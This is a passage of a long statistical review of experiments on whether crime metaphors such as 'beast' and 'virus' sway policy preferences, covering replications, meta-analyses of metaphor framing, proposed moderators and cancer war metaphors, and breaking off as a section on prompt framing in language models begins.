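Thibodeau and Boroditsky ran a second new experiment that avoids the coding problem. Its 521 participants chose between more street patrols and education reform with after-school programmes. Of those who read "beast", 61.0% preferred patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who read "virus". This is the clearest evidence in the reply, since both sides agree that patrols are enforcement and education is reform.

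The paper gives *p* = .039 for this result, which appears to come from the wrong test. The value matches a comparison of the share of all choices that fitted the metaphor, 284 of 521, with 50%. If the metaphor had no effect, 50% would be the right benchmark only if the two groups were the same size or the two policies were equally popular. The published percentages fit only one division of the participants, with 175 of 287 "beast" readers and 125 of 234 "virus" readers choosing patrols. The beast group was larger and patrols were the more popular policy, so about 50.8% of choices would have fitted the metaphor by chance.

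Comparing the two groups directly, using these reconstructed counts, gives *p* ≈ .08. The gap is 7.6 points, with a confidence interval from about −1 to +16. A one-tailed test, which looks only for a difference in the predicted direction, would give *p* ≈ .04. Researchers can justify such a test if they commit to it beforehand, but the paper does not describe the result as one-tailed.

Averaging several experiments can reveal an effect that none of them shows convincingly alone. Under the new coding, which counts neighbourhood watches as reform, "beast" readers were ahead by 4.9 points in the Amsterdam experiment, 5.1 in the first new experiment and 7.6 in the second. The average lead, with more weight on the more precise results, is about 6 points, with a confidence interval from 1 to 11. Under the old coding, the average is −1, with an interval from −7 to +4. So the 2014 data support a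 metaphor effect only under the new coding, and the best estimate is then about half the 11 points found in 2013. For comparison, Republicans in the two-policy experiment were 22 points more likely than Democrats to choose patrols.

Neither of the new experiments had a neutral control, so neither can show which metaphor caused any difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky considered "horrific problem" as a control, and people rated it about as severe as "beast" and "virus". But they rated it a far more conventional way to talk about crime, at an average of 73 out of 100, against 33 for "beast" and 40 for "virus". A difference between "beast" and "horrific problem" could therefore come from the unfamiliarity of "beast" rather than from the metaphor.

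### A German replication

The Amsterdam experiments and the reply all asked people to choose from a list. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, repeated the first Addison experiment, in which people proposed their own solutions. They translated the original report into German and gave it on paper to 122 university students and graduates. Half read a metaphor ("crime is a virus") and half a simile ("crime is like a virus"). The researchers included the simile as a precaution because "beast" is an unusual metaphor for crime in German. Metaphor and simile produced similar answers overall, so they combined the two groups.

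Seven people made no concrete suggestion, which left 115. In the beast group, 19 answers leaned towards enforcement, 25 towards reform, and 13 gave equal weight to both. In the virus group, the figures were 10, 31 and 17. Most students with a clear preference wanted reform, the opposite of the American result in 2011.

More than a quarter of all answers were mixed, and the conclusion depends on how they are counted. Christmann and Göhring left them out. Enforcement then made up 43% of the beast group's answers and 24% of the virus group's, and a one-tailed test gave *p* = .034 (about .07 two-tailed). In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky split each mixed answer equally between enforcement and reform. Scored that way, the German figures are 45% and 32%, and Christmann and Göhring acknowledge that the difference is not significant. Their counts give a two-tailed *p* of about .16, so even a one-tailed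 test would not be significant.

They justified their choice by saying that splitting so many mixed answers would have blurred the difference between the categories. It would have, but the blurring may accurately reflect people's views. A person who wants both more police and better schools does not clearly lean either way, and excluding such people makes the sample look more divided than it was. Changing the scoring also makes the study a less direct replication of the 2011 experiment.

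The study was too small to settle the question. Christmann and Göhring planned for a medium effect, Cohen's *w* of .3, and calculated that they needed 88 people. But the 2011 result corresponds to a *w* of only about .18, and 115 people give roughly an even chance of detecting an effect that small. If there is no effect, a test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time, however large the sample, so the researchers did not need to worry that a very large sample might make coincidental differences significant.

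The size of the gap is more informative than the *p*-value. The gap is 19 points without the mixed answers and 13 points with them, compared with 17 in the original experiment. The confidence interval for the 13-point gap runs from about −5 to +30, so the German data are consistent with the original effect, a much smaller one, or none.

### How replications get their labels

The German paper's abstract states that the researchers "were able to replicate the main effect of the original study", but does not mention that the result was not significant under the original scoring. This omission has affected how the study is recorded in an atlas of more than 4,400 findings and their replication attempts, run by FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research. The atlas lists the German study as a "successful" replication of Thibodeau and Boroditsky's 2011 paper, and notes that it took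 the outcome from the abstract.

The record lists no other replication. The Amsterdam experiments may be missing because their title describes them as a follow-up to the 2013 paper, although both papers test the same claim. Someone who looked up only the 2011 paper would therefore find one attempt, which succeeded. FORRT's *Has this study been replicated?* warns that its coverage is incomplete and that a record is not a verdict on any paper. It also shows the sentence behind each label, which makes the label easy to check. As of late 2026, no later direct replication of the 2011 experiment appears to be in print.

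Larger projects use stricter rules. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) tested 274 claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018, using procedures that reviewers had approved beforehand. The replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effect. For 151 claims, or 55%, the result was statistically significant and in the original pattern. None of the beast and virus experiments since 2013 comes close to combining that much power with an analysis fixed in advance. Calling the German study "failed" would be no more informative than calling it "successful", because it had only an even chance of detecting the effect, so missing it is weak evidence that the effect is absent.

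Thibodeau and Boroditsky drew a different lesson from their dispute with the Amsterdam group. They argued that researchers should judge whole lines of investigation rather than single replications, because interpreting one experiment may depend on norms and control conditions from others. Their reply is an example, since nobody could have examined the role of neighbourhood watches without the shared data. But this approach also gives a finding's defenders more ways to explain a failed replication. If researchers can reinterpret an answer after seeing who chose it, a replication can hardly count against the original claim. Collecting the norms and publishing the coding before the experiment would keep the benefit and remove most of that freedom.

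The original result is still used as a standard example of framing. In a 2024 review, Flusberg and colleagues, including Thibodeau, use the beast and virus metaphors to illustrate how a frame organises a reader's picture of an issue. In the same discussion, they caution that researchers have not consistently replicated another well-known finding, that asking people about "being a voter" instead of "voting" raises turnout. They give no such caution about the crime experiments.

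## How large is the effect across all the experiments?

The crime experiments all used one topic, and most were too small to measure a modest effect precisely. A meta-analysis addresses both problems by averaging results from experiments on many issues. In three meta-analyses of metaphor and persuasion, readers moved slightly in the direction the metaphor suggested. Brugman and colleagues give the most detailed figures for politics, with an average Cohen's *d* of 0.11 across 91 studies and 34,783 participants. For studies that changed only the metaphorical words, the average is 0.04, enough to raise support for a policy from 50% to just under 52%.

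### How a meta-analysis pools studies

Each study gives an estimate of the effect, *d*, and a variance, *v*, which is larger when the estimate is less precise. A fixed-effect model weights each study by 1/*v*, so a study of 5,000 people has more influence than a study of 50, whereas a simple average would count them equally. But the model assumes that all the studies measure the same true effect, which is implausible when one experiment tests describing politics as a war and another tests comparing geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) to a natural process.

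A random-effects model assumes that the true effect differs from study to study, with a variance called τ² (tau squared), and estimates the centre of that spread:

average d = Σ(w × d) / Σw, where w = 1 / (v + τ²)

If two studies have 100 and 1,000 participants, each split into two equal groups, their variances are about 0.04 and 0.004, so a fixed-effect model gives the larger study ten times the weight. If τ² is 0.01, a random-effects model gives it only 3.6 times the weight. The random-effects model usually produces a wider, more cautious confidence interval. But it also gives small studies more weight, so if they exaggerate the effect, the average will too.

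Brugman and colleagues used a random-effects model because the studies they combined differed in aims and design. The results varied accordingly, with an *I*² of 69%, meaning that an estimated 69% of the variation among results is due to real differences between studies rather than to chance. Because *I*² is a proportion, readers need a prediction interval to see how far apart the true effects are.

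### Three averages

Sopory and Dillard (2002), in *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, pooled experiments from 1983 to 2000 that compared metaphorical messages with literal ones. They report effects as a correlation, *r*, which is zero if the two versions are equally persuasive. For attitude change, the average was .07, so the choice of version accounted for about half a percent of the variation in attitudes. With two groups of equal size, a correlation converts to Cohen's *d* as follows:

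d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

An *r* of .07 is equivalent to a *d* of 0.14. Sopory and Dillard compared six explanations for the advantage of metaphor, and the results best supported the idea that a metaphor makes a message better organised. Thibodeau and Boroditsky later explained the Addison results in a similar way. Metaphors made the speaker seem slightly more dynamic (*r* = .06), but not more competent or of better character.

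In the same paper, Sopory and Dillard report a much larger effect under what they call optimal conditions, when a message uses a single, novel metaphor with a familiar target, places it early and does not extend it. Under those conditions *r* rose to .42, a *d* of about 0.93, which would raise support from 50% to 82%. This figure needs caution because the researchers tested seven moderators, and the best combination from such a search tends to look better than it is. The Amsterdam group's more literal crime report nearly met the conditions, with "beast" in the first sentence and no supporting metaphors, but the group detected no effect.

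In a second overview, which covers experiments from 2001 to 2015 on a range of topics, the average effect is *r* = .09 (95% confidence interval .06 to .12), or *d* = 0.18 (0.12 to 0.24).

Brugman and colleagues included only studies published between 2000 and 2017 that tested written or spoken messages about politics and compared the metaphor with a non-metaphorical version. About two-thirds of the studies took place in the United States, and about a third used student samples. They scored a result as positive if participants responded as the metaphor implied and negative if they responded the opposite way. For example, comparing geoengineering to a natural process should make people like it more, while covering an election as a military campaign should make them think less of the news. In the 48 of 91 studies that had several outcome measures, they combined these into one effect so that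 no participant was counted twice.

### Words and concepts

The overall average of 0.11 combines two kinds of experiment with very different results. In metaphorical-words framing, the two versions of a text differ in their metaphorical expressions. One study, for instance, described politics with or without words such as "battle", "fight" and "attack", and measured support for political violence. In metaphorical-concepts framing, the whole message follows a metaphor's logic, whether or not it uses metaphorical words. An example is the "game frame", which treats an election as a contest.

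The average effect was 0.04 in the 55 metaphorical-words studies (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.07) and 0.22 in the 36 metaphorical-concepts studies (0.15 to 0.29). A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (*p* < .001). The overall average therefore describes neither kind of study well, and it depends on how many of each kind researchers happened to run.

Brugman and colleagues suggest that concept frames work better because the metaphor is a larger part of the message. A simpler possible explanation is that the two versions of the message contain different information. For example, a story about campaign tactics and a story about the candidates' policies report different facts, and readers may be responding to those facts.

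The way the researchers identified concept frames makes this hard to rule out. They looked up the name of each frame in a dictionary and counted it as metaphorical if the name's basic meaning was more concrete than the topic. The "game frame" qualified, while the "ethical frame" and the "issue frame" did not. A frame could count as metaphorical because of the label researchers had given it, even if the text participants read contained no metaphor. The more relevant figure for the claim that wording alone changes opinions is 0.04.

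It is also well below the 0.14 and 0.18 from the two broader meta-analyses, although those also dealt with metaphorical words. The difference may be due to the focus on politics. Brugman and colleagues note that political language is already full of metaphors, so one more may not give readers a new way to think. People may also hold firmer opinions on politics than on the other topics in the broader analyses.

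### Beliefs, attitudes and intentions

The size of the effect also depends on what researchers asked about. Brugman and colleagues sorted the outcomes into beliefs (such as who is to blame or how serious a threat is), attitudes (such as policy preferences or political cynicism) and intentions (such as whether to vote).

| Outcome | All frames | Metaphorical words | Metaphorical concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
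| Beliefs | 0.29 (23 studies) | 0.27 (16 studies) | 0.33 (7 studies) |
| Attitudes | 0.10 (79 studies) | 0.03 (44 studies) | 0.20 (35 studies) |
| Intentions | Not significant (10 studies) | Not significant (5 studies) | Not significant (5 studies) |
| All outcomes | 0.11 (91 studies) | 0.04 (55 studies) | 0.22 (36 studies) |

Metaphorical words had a much larger effect on beliefs than on attitudes, though the estimate for beliefs is imprecise, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.48. The difference makes sense if a metaphor mainly changes how readers picture a problem. War metaphors, for example, make an issue seem more urgent, as Flusberg and colleagues note in their review, but a reader can find a problem urgent without changing their mind about the solution. The crime experiments asked for views on policy, which count as attitudes, so the closest average for them is the attitude figure of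 0.03, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.06.

Brugman and colleagues have too little data to support their conclusion that metaphors do not affect intentions. They report an effect of 0.10 for intentions, the same as for attitudes, though their confidence interval (−0.02 to 0.27) and test statistic (1.69) both imply about 0.12. The result is not significant mainly because only ten studies measured intentions. None of the 91 studies measured people's behavior.

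### The missing crime study

The 91 studies do not include Thibodeau and Boroditsky's 2011 paper, whose experiments started the crime dispute. Brugman and colleagues excluded it because it had no neutral control, and the 2013 experiments could not have met that requirement either. The meta-analysis does include all four Amsterdam experiments, which had a neutral control and found no effect.

Excluding the original experiments doesn't count against them, since the reason was their design, not their quality. But the average isn't further support for them, because it comes from experiments that used other metaphors and made a different comparison, between a metaphor and plain language.

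The averages can still provide a rough benchmark. If "beast" raised support for enforcement by a *d* of 0.04 compared with a neutral text, and "virus" lowered it by the same amount, the gap between the two groups would be about 3 percentage points. The observed gap was 17 points in the first Addison experiment and 11 points across the 2013 experiments. Either metaphors affect views on crime unusually strongly, or the early results overstated the effect.

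### Are unfavourable results missing?

Studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published, and a meta-analysis that misses them will overstate the effect. Brugman and colleagues ran several checks for this problem, known as publication bias, and got conflicting results.

Two of the tests look for a link between a study's size and its result. If journals prefer significant findings, small published studies will tend to show larger effects. Both the rank correlation test (Kendall's tau = 0.23, *p* < .01) and Egger's regression (*p* < .001) found this pattern. Egger's coefficient was 1.26, which means that results tend to increase by 1.26 times a study's standard error. By that estimate, a study with 200 participants in two equal groups would report a *d* about 0.12 higher than a similar study with 2,000, a difference as large as the overall average effect.

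Small studies can have larger effects for legitimate reasons, such as stronger materials or closer supervision. The mix of word frames and concept frames is a less likely explanation, because the concept-frame studies had larger effects but were also slightly bigger on average (407 participants against 366).

The trim-and-fill method gave a more reassuring result, adding only one study and leaving the average effect at 0.11. The method starts from a funnel plot, which charts each study's effect against its precision. Without bias, the points should scatter evenly around the average. If small studies with weak results seem to be missing from one side, the method fills them in and recalculates the average. But when true effects vary as much as they do in this literature, the variation can hide a gap in the plot.

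The p-curve also indicated that at least some of the effects are real. This method examines how the significant *p*-values are distributed between 0 and .05. If researchers had repeatedly adjusted their analyses until they just reached significance, many values would lie close to .05. Real effects produce more values near zero, and that was the clear pattern here. However, the p-curve ignores non-significant studies, so it cannot show how many are missing. A literature can contain real effects and still exaggerate their average size.

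A more direct check is to compare journal articles with less widely published work. The 68 studies from journal articles averaged 0.13, and the 23 from dissertations, conference papers and a book chapter averaged 0.05 (interval −0.03 to 0.12), so the second group alone does not establish any effect. The difference between the groups is suggestive but could be due to chance (*p* = .07). Effects may also have shrunk over the years, but the evidence is similarly uncertain (*p* = .09).

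Brugman and colleagues accept that the true effect may be smaller than their average. They ran the checks for bias on all 91 studies together, so it is unclear how much bias affects the metaphorical-words figure. The confidence interval for that figure starts at 0.01, so even a small downward correction could make it include zero.

### What the numbers mean in votes and participants

We can convert *d* into percentage points if we assume that opinions on a policy form a bell curve and that everyone above a certain point supports the policy. If half of people support it at first and a metaphor moves everyone up by *d* standard deviations, the share who support it becomes Φ(*d*), the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *d*.

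The number of people an experiment needs rises steeply as the effect gets smaller. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, with opinions measured on a rating scale, the formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Halving the effect size quadruples the sample needed to detect it. A question with two possible answers needs over 50% more people than a rating scale, because it records which side someone is on but not how strongly they feel.

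| Type of frame | Average *d* | Support rises from 50% to | People per group, rating scale | People per group, yes/no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphorical words | 0.04 | 51.6% | 9,800 | 15,400 |
| All frames | 0.11 | 54.4% | 1,300 | 2,000 |
| Metaphorical concepts | 0.22 | 58.7% | 325 | 510 |

The change is smaller when opinion is already lopsided. From a starting point of 80%, a *d* of 0.04 adds only 1.1 points.

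Very few experiments are close to the size required for metaphorical words, which is two groups of 9,800 people. That is almost as many people as all 55 metaphorical-words studies had together. The average metaphorical-words study had 366 participants. If it divided them into two equal groups, it would have about a 7% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.04, barely above the 5% chance of a false positive if the metaphor had no effect.

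One more null result therefore changes little. *Exploring metaphor's communicative effects in reasoning on vaccination*, an experiment outside the pooled studies, found no main effect of a metaphor on trust in institutions, intentions to get vaccinated or acceptance of the text's conclusion. This result conflicts with the idea that metaphors are reliably powerful, but it is what we would usually see if the true effect were very small. A striking positive result from a small study is no more informative. With 183 people per group, an observed *d* must be about 0.2 or more to reach significance, which is five times the average effect for metaphorical words.

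Even a shift of 1.6 points could change a close election, and Brugman and colleagues observe that a few votes can decide who leads a country. But the experiments measured opinions after one controlled exposure to a text, whereas people in a campaign also hear the other side.

### How metaphor compares with other framing

The evidence for framing effects in general is stronger. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions. But the effects on behaviour were negligible, and framing had only small effects in more realistic studies where people met competing frames.

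Equivalence framing can also have large effects. McDonald (2021) pooled 146 experiments on moral judgments, with 49,564 participants, in which the wording emphasised, for example, lives saved or lives lost. When different people read the two versions, the average *d* was 0.50, although there was evidence of publication bias here too. On the same bell-curve conversion, an effect of that size would move support from 50% to 69%. Metaphor's average effect in political texts is less than a tenth as large when only the words change, so it would be a mistake to cite results like these as evidence for metaphor.

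Metaphor also tends to persuade less than most other ways of arguing about a policy. *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric* (Blumenau and Lauderdale, 2021) tested 336 short arguments, which used 14 types of rhetoric to argue for and against 12 British policies, such as a sugar tax and a third runway at Heathrow. Participants saw pairs of arguments and chose the more persuasive one. Arguments using metaphor and imagery were among the weakest on average, along with personal attacks, while appeals to expert authority were among the strongest.

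People may misjudge what persuades them, so the researchers ran a second experiment that measured whether the arguments changed other people's stated opinions. The earlier ratings were a good predictor of which arguments did. The study compared metaphorical arguments with different arguments, not with literal versions of themselves, so it does not show what a metaphor adds to an argument. Its results also show that generalising from one text is risky, because the differences between arguments of the same type were much larger than the average differences between types. Some appeals to authority, for example, were among the least persuasive arguments.

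## Can we say when metaphors work and when they do not?

A small average effect could hide large effects in some conditions and no effect, or even a reversed one, in others. The Amsterdam group interpreted its own results this way in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, suggesting that the absence of an effect pointed to "boundary conditions". A moderator is a condition that strengthens, weakens or reverses an effect. Researchers have proposed several for metaphor, including how often the text repeats the metaphor, whether readers notice it, how fitting or familiar it seems, and the reader's politics.

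### Repeating the metaphor

The supporting metaphors in the original Addison report suit both a beast and a virus, so they may not strengthen either frame. *The value of deliberate metaphor* (Reijnierse, 2017) describes two experiments that removed this ambiguity, which were first published as *How viruses and beasts affect our opinions (or not)*. American participants read a short news item quoting Addison's mayor. Its five versions were equally long and had metaphors in zero to four sentences. One experiment (354 people) used virus metaphors such as "cure" and "symptom", and the other (361 people) used beast metaphors such as "predatory" and "prey on".

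Participants then rated the effectiveness of four enforcement policies and four reform policies. A pre-test had confirmed that people saw these as two distinct sets, which avoids the dispute over neighbourhood watches. The researchers predicted that policies matching the metaphor would get higher ratings as the number of metaphorical sentences rose.

| Sentences with metaphors | Virus text: average rating of reform | Beast text: average rating of enforcement |
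|---|---|---|
| None | 5.25 | 4.69 |
| 1 | 5.18 | 4.95 |
| 2 | 5.29 | 4.83 |
| 3 | 5.29 | 5.13 |
| 4 | 5.52 | 5.13 |

The researchers tested whether the five averages differed at all, and found no significant difference for the virus (*p* = .35) or the beast (*p* = .14, or .07 after allowing for party). They concluded that the data gave limited support to their prediction. But they had predicted an order for the groups, which their test ignores. A test for a steady rise, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, gives *p* ≈ .09 for the virus and *p* ≈ .02 for the beast. Compared with no metaphors, four sentences of metaphors raised the ratings by a *d* of about 0.27 for the virus and 0.35 for the beast.

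These figures are stronger evidence for extended metaphors than the researchers' conclusion suggests, but the trend test was unplanned. Readers also found the texts more vivid when they contained more metaphors, and a vivid account of crime might increase support for enforcement regardless of which metaphor it used.

Reijnierse also reports a trend in the opposite set of policies, with readers rating enforcement as less effective the more virus metaphors they read. This trend does not appear in the average ratings, which were 4.57, 4.94, 4.97, 4.50 and 4.77 for texts with zero, one, two, three and four metaphorical sentences.

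Other research on extended metaphors has mixed results. Sopory and Dillard's optimal conditions, described earlier, include *not* extending the metaphor. Thibodeau found that extending it helps when the policy is also described in the metaphor's terms. Readers of a crime-as-virus text were keener on social reforms described as "treatments", though not on "treating" crime with a larger police force. Given these mixed results, a researcher who finds no effect can explain it by saying the metaphor was too long or too short.

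### Noticing that a word is a metaphor

Gerard Steen's Deliberate Metaphor Theory separates metaphors that people use *as* metaphors from those that are just the normal way of talking. Reijnierse illustrates the difference with Wouter Bos, the Dutch finance minister who nationalised a bank for €17 billion without first asking parliament. Bos later defended this by saying that the fire brigade doesn't hold a meeting before putting out a fire. He was inviting listeners to think about firefighters. If he had said that he "had to rescue the bank", that would also have been a metaphor, but listeners would have had no particular reason to think about rescues.

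On this theory, a metaphor has more potential to change opinions when the text draws attention to its source domain, for example by extending the metaphor. Extended metaphors should therefore be easier to remember. In 2017 Thibodeau reanalysed the Amsterdam group's data to test this prediction and found no support for it. He did find effects of the frame, but they are not independent confirmation, because they come from the same participants in whom the Amsterdam group had found none.

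Thibodeau and Boroditsky take almost the opposite view, that metaphors can work covertly. In their 2015 reply, they pooled data from 1,123 people in their own experiments and the largest Amsterdam one. About 65% could recall the metaphor, and they found that those who did were no more likely to choose a matching policy than those who did not. But the estimate is imprecise. Among "beast" readers, the confidence interval for the difference runs from those who remembered being about 7 percentage points less likely to choose enforcement to about 11 points more likely, assuming that roughly half would choose it anyway.

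Memory is also only an indirect measure of noticing. A more direct test of Steen's theory would check whether an explicit comparison has a different effect from an ordinary metaphor. The German replication came close to this by using similes, but it was too small to be conclusive.

### Aptness and familiarity

*The War on Prevention II* (Hauser and Schwarz, 2020) mentions two reasons a metaphor might fail. It might seem wrong for its subject, which makes the text harder to process, or it might be so familiar that people already have it in mind and the text can't activate it much further. These explanations can make opposite predictions about an unfamiliar metaphor, which leaves more to activate but may also seem less apt.

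*Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support* (Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong, 2022) tested whether a metaphor's familiarity matters, using an invented newspaper article in favour of United Nations intervention in a war. Depending on the version, the region risked being "trapped" in war (a conventional metaphor), "entangled" in it (a novel one) or "involved" in it (the literal control). The researchers expected novel metaphors to make the article more enjoyable, conventional ones to make it seem clearer and better argued, and both to raise support for the policy.

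In the first experiment, with 331 people, the novel version got higher ratings for text quality than the literal one (5.63 against 5.28 out of 7), and higher ratings were linked to a more favourable view of the policy. That link disappeared in two later experiments, which used a shorter article and 909 people in all. Novel metaphors seemed to work there by making the text feel fresh and enjoyable. How novelty changed a metaphor's effect apparently depended on the length of the article.

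There are simpler reasons for caution. In the first experiment, people said whether they agreed with the policy before they rated the article, so they may have liked the article because they agreed with it. The novel phrases also lost much of their novelty in context. People who saw the phrases in isolation rated all five as more novel than the conventional versions, but readers of the full article did so for only two.

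### The reader's politics

Republicans seemed less responsive to the crime metaphors in 2011 and 2013, but later data give little support for this pattern. In the beast experiment with extended metaphors, the effect did not vary reliably by party. The virus experiment found only weak evidence that it did (*p* = .09), and only for enforcement policies. In their 2015 analyses, Thibodeau and Boroditsky used a model-selection procedure that could let the metaphor's effect vary by party. None of the best models they report included that interaction, although some let the effect vary with age, education, sex or reading time.

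Studies of this size would be unlikely to detect a political moderator anyway. Suppose a metaphor has an effect of *d* = 0.2 on Democrats and none on Republicans. An experiment needs about 785 Democrats for an 80% chance of detecting the effect on them. It needs about 3,100 people, half from each party, for the same chance of detecting that the effect differs between parties, because it must estimate two effects and compare them.

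### When war metaphors backfire

Public health campaigns often describe cancer as an enemy to motivate people. In *The war on prevention* (2015), Hauser and Schwarz predicted that this would discourage some forms of prevention, because fighting an enemy has little to do with limiting one's own behaviour. In one experiment with 313 people, described by Cancer Digest (2014), participants who read about colorectal cancer as "an enemy uprising of abnormal cellular growth" reported weaker intentions to take preventive steps than those who read a version without enemy metaphors. Hauser told Cancer Today that five key words in a paragraph were enough to reduce such intentions, but cautioned that "These are small studies".

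The 2020 paper tested whether battle metaphors make treatment seem harder. In the first two studies, people read about Susan, a school bus driver who would either "treat her cancer" or "fight the cancer that has invaded and attacked her body". In the other two, they read about Joe, who faced either a "battle" or a "journey". Participants rated the treatment's difficulty from 1 to 7.

| Study | People | Battle | Comparison | Cohen's *d* | *p* |
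|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Battle or no metaphor | 196 | 6.18 | 5.91 | 0.32 | .028 |
| 2. Battle or no metaphor | 341 | 5.95 | 5.86 | 0.10 | .349 |
| 3. Battle or journey | 234 | 6.12 | 5.96 | 0.16 | .213 |
| 4. Battle or journey | 200 | 6.37 | 6.01 | 0.43 | .002 |

Two of the studies produced a significant result and two did not. Chance is enough to explain this pattern, without a moderator such as the questions about Susan's recovery that came before the difficulty ratings in study 1 but not in study 2. Hauser and Schwarz pooled the studies and found an average *d* of 0.23 (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.35). If that were the true effect in every study, samples of these sizes would on average produce between one and two significant results out of four. The four estimates also vary no more than we would expect by chance.

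The paper's other results are less clear. People who read about Joe's battle were more fatalistic about preventing cancer than those who read about his journey, averaging 2.53 against 2.24 on a five-point scale (*p* = .018). There was no neutral version, so the difference could mean that "journey" made people less fatalistic, not that "battle" made them more so. More people had also dropped out of the battle group by then (19% against 11%).

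Hauser and Schwarz expected battle metaphors to have one benefit, which was to make people more vigilant and less likely to put off seeing a doctor about a possible symptom. They found no such effect, as 33% of the battle group and 30% of the journey group counted as likely to delay. But with about 100 people per group, the true share likely to delay could be anywhere from about 10 percentage points lower with the battle metaphor to 16 points higher. They suggested that the metaphor might still motivate patients, who worry more about cancer, but they had not tested any patients.

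Hostile metaphors have also helped in some studies that Hauser and Schwarz review. Describing flu as a beast, a riot, an army or a weed made people more willing to get vaccinated, and leaflets that portrayed the sun as hostile made them more willing to wear sunscreen. Perhaps such metaphors encourage defensive action but not self-restraint. This fits the results so far, and researchers could test it by using the same metaphor to promote both kinds of behaviour.

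### What to expect from the next study

*Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) examined whether moderators make persuasion more predictable. It reanalysed 30 meta-analyses covering 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. Each meta-analysis compared two ways of writing a message, such as with or without humour. The average effect in a typical meta-analysis was a correlation of about .10 (*d* = 0.20).

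For metaphor, they used the 91 studies that Brugman and colleagues had collected. The average was *r* = .070, with a 95% confidence interval from .047 to .094 and a 95% prediction interval from −.119 to .254. The confidence interval shows where the *average* effect probably lies. The prediction interval shows where the true effect in a new, similar study probably lies, and is calculated as follows:

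prediction interval = average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across studies, SE is the standard error of the average, and *t* is close to 2. The published intervals imply that τ is about 0.095 and SE about 0.012, which gives

0.070 ± 1.99 × √(0.095² + 0.012²) = 0.070 ± 0.19,

or roughly −0.12 to 0.26. More studies would reduce SE and narrow the confidence interval, but the prediction interval would barely change, because almost all of its width comes from τ.

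If half the readers of a literal text support a policy, then on the bell-curve conversion used earlier, average support among readers of the metaphorical text would be about 56%. In the next study, though, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 70%. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the metaphor lowers support in nearly a quarter of cases. Some of this spread comes from pooling studies of metaphorical words with studies of metaphorical concepts, which Brugman and colleagues found to have different effects.

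Specifying moderators did little to help predict effects across the 30 kinds of message. The prediction interval included both positive and negative effects for 28 of the 30 overall averages (93%), 90 of the 93 averages under one specified condition (97%), and 211 of the 214 under two (99%). Even when O'Keefe and Hoeken picked the condition with the narrowest interval for each kind of message, the typical width fell only from 0.52 to 0.40.

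The 99% is weaker evidence than it looks, because only nine kinds of message had enough studies to examine two moderators together, and two of those kinds supplied 63% of the 214 averages, often from overlapping sets of studies. O'Keefe and Hoeken also acknowledge that meta-analyses tend to use moderators that are easy to code from published reports, so subtler moderators might do better. But for now, their results give little reason to expect that adding a condition or two will make a metaphor's effect dependable.

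### When is a boundary condition a fair explanation?

If effects vary this much, some replications will fail even when the original finding was correct. O'Keefe and Hoeken make this point, and it supports the idea that a failed replication may reveal a boundary condition. But knowing that effects vary does not explain why a particular study found no effect.

Before looking for a moderator, researchers should check that the original result and the replication differ by more than chance. The German replication found a gap close to the American one, so there is no discrepancy to explain. If neighbourhood watches count as enforcement, the largest Amsterdam experiment's result differs from the 2013 one by about 17 points, with a margin of error of about 12. A moderator could account for this difference, but so could an exaggerated original result or the disputed coding.

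A moderator becomes a serious explanation when researchers name it, predict the direction of its effect and test the interaction on new data. The extended-metaphor experiments largely did this, and their prediction mostly failed, according to the Amsterdam group's own analysis.

After that result, Reijnierse lists further possibilities, including readers' knowledge of the topic, their political sophistication and their personality, and whether the proposed policies were too far removed from the metaphor. Any of these might matter and would be reasonable to test in new experiments, but they are too easy to produce as explanations of the old one. Every replication differs from the original in its participants, date and materials, so there is always a difference to blame. Searching the data for conditions under which the metaphor works doesn't solve this either. If a metaphor has no effect on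 anyone and a researcher runs ten independent tests for moderators at the 5% level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will be significant.

A claim that metaphors work "under the right conditions" is unfalsifiable if its defenders identify the conditions only after seeing the results. Defenders who say that a small change in wording, audience or year can remove the effect of "beast" must also accept that the original experiments are evidence about that text and those readers, not about metaphors in general. Both points apply to claims about models, such as Hu and colleagues' claim that larger models are more sensitive to metaphors.

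### No exact literal equivalent

Defenders' best reply is that language depends on context, so we should expect this sensitivity. Thibodeau and Boroditsky hold that "beast" changes how readers understand the rest of the report, which fits the finding that the word had no detectable effect when it came at the end. An experimenter who rewrites the surrounding sentences may therefore remove the context that makes the metaphor work.

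They also argue that no neutral control exists. "Problem" makes crime sound less severe than "beast" does, and it is also a far more ordinary way to describe crime. Deleting the noun to leave "Crime is ravaging the city" creates another text with its own associations. So if "beast" and "problem" produce the same answers, we can't conclude that "beast" has no effect, because the two words may influence readers equally for different reasons.

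This is a sound objection to relying on any single control, but it applies equally to positive results. If "beast" makes readers more punitive than "problem" does, the cause could be that the word is severe or unusual rather than that it is a metaphor. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by using several controls, some as severe as the metaphor and others as unusual, and checking whether the effect holds in each comparison.

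Two metaphors can also be compared with each other even when they have no exact equivalent. Thibodeau and Boroditsky's raters judged "beast" and "virus" to be about equally severe and equally metaphorical, so neither quality is likely to explain a difference in readers' answers. If the size of that difference varies with context, researchers can address this by testing many pairs of texts and counting how often the predicted difference appears.

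## Does rewording a prompt change a model's judgments?

Rewording a prompt often changes a language model's answer, sometimes drastically. But few researchers have tested metaphors in prompts, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of framing, such as politically loaded terms. Models also give different answers to plain paraphrases of a question, and even to the same question asked twice. A difference between the answers to two frames is evidence of a framing effect only if it is larger than this variation.

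### Tests of metaphor

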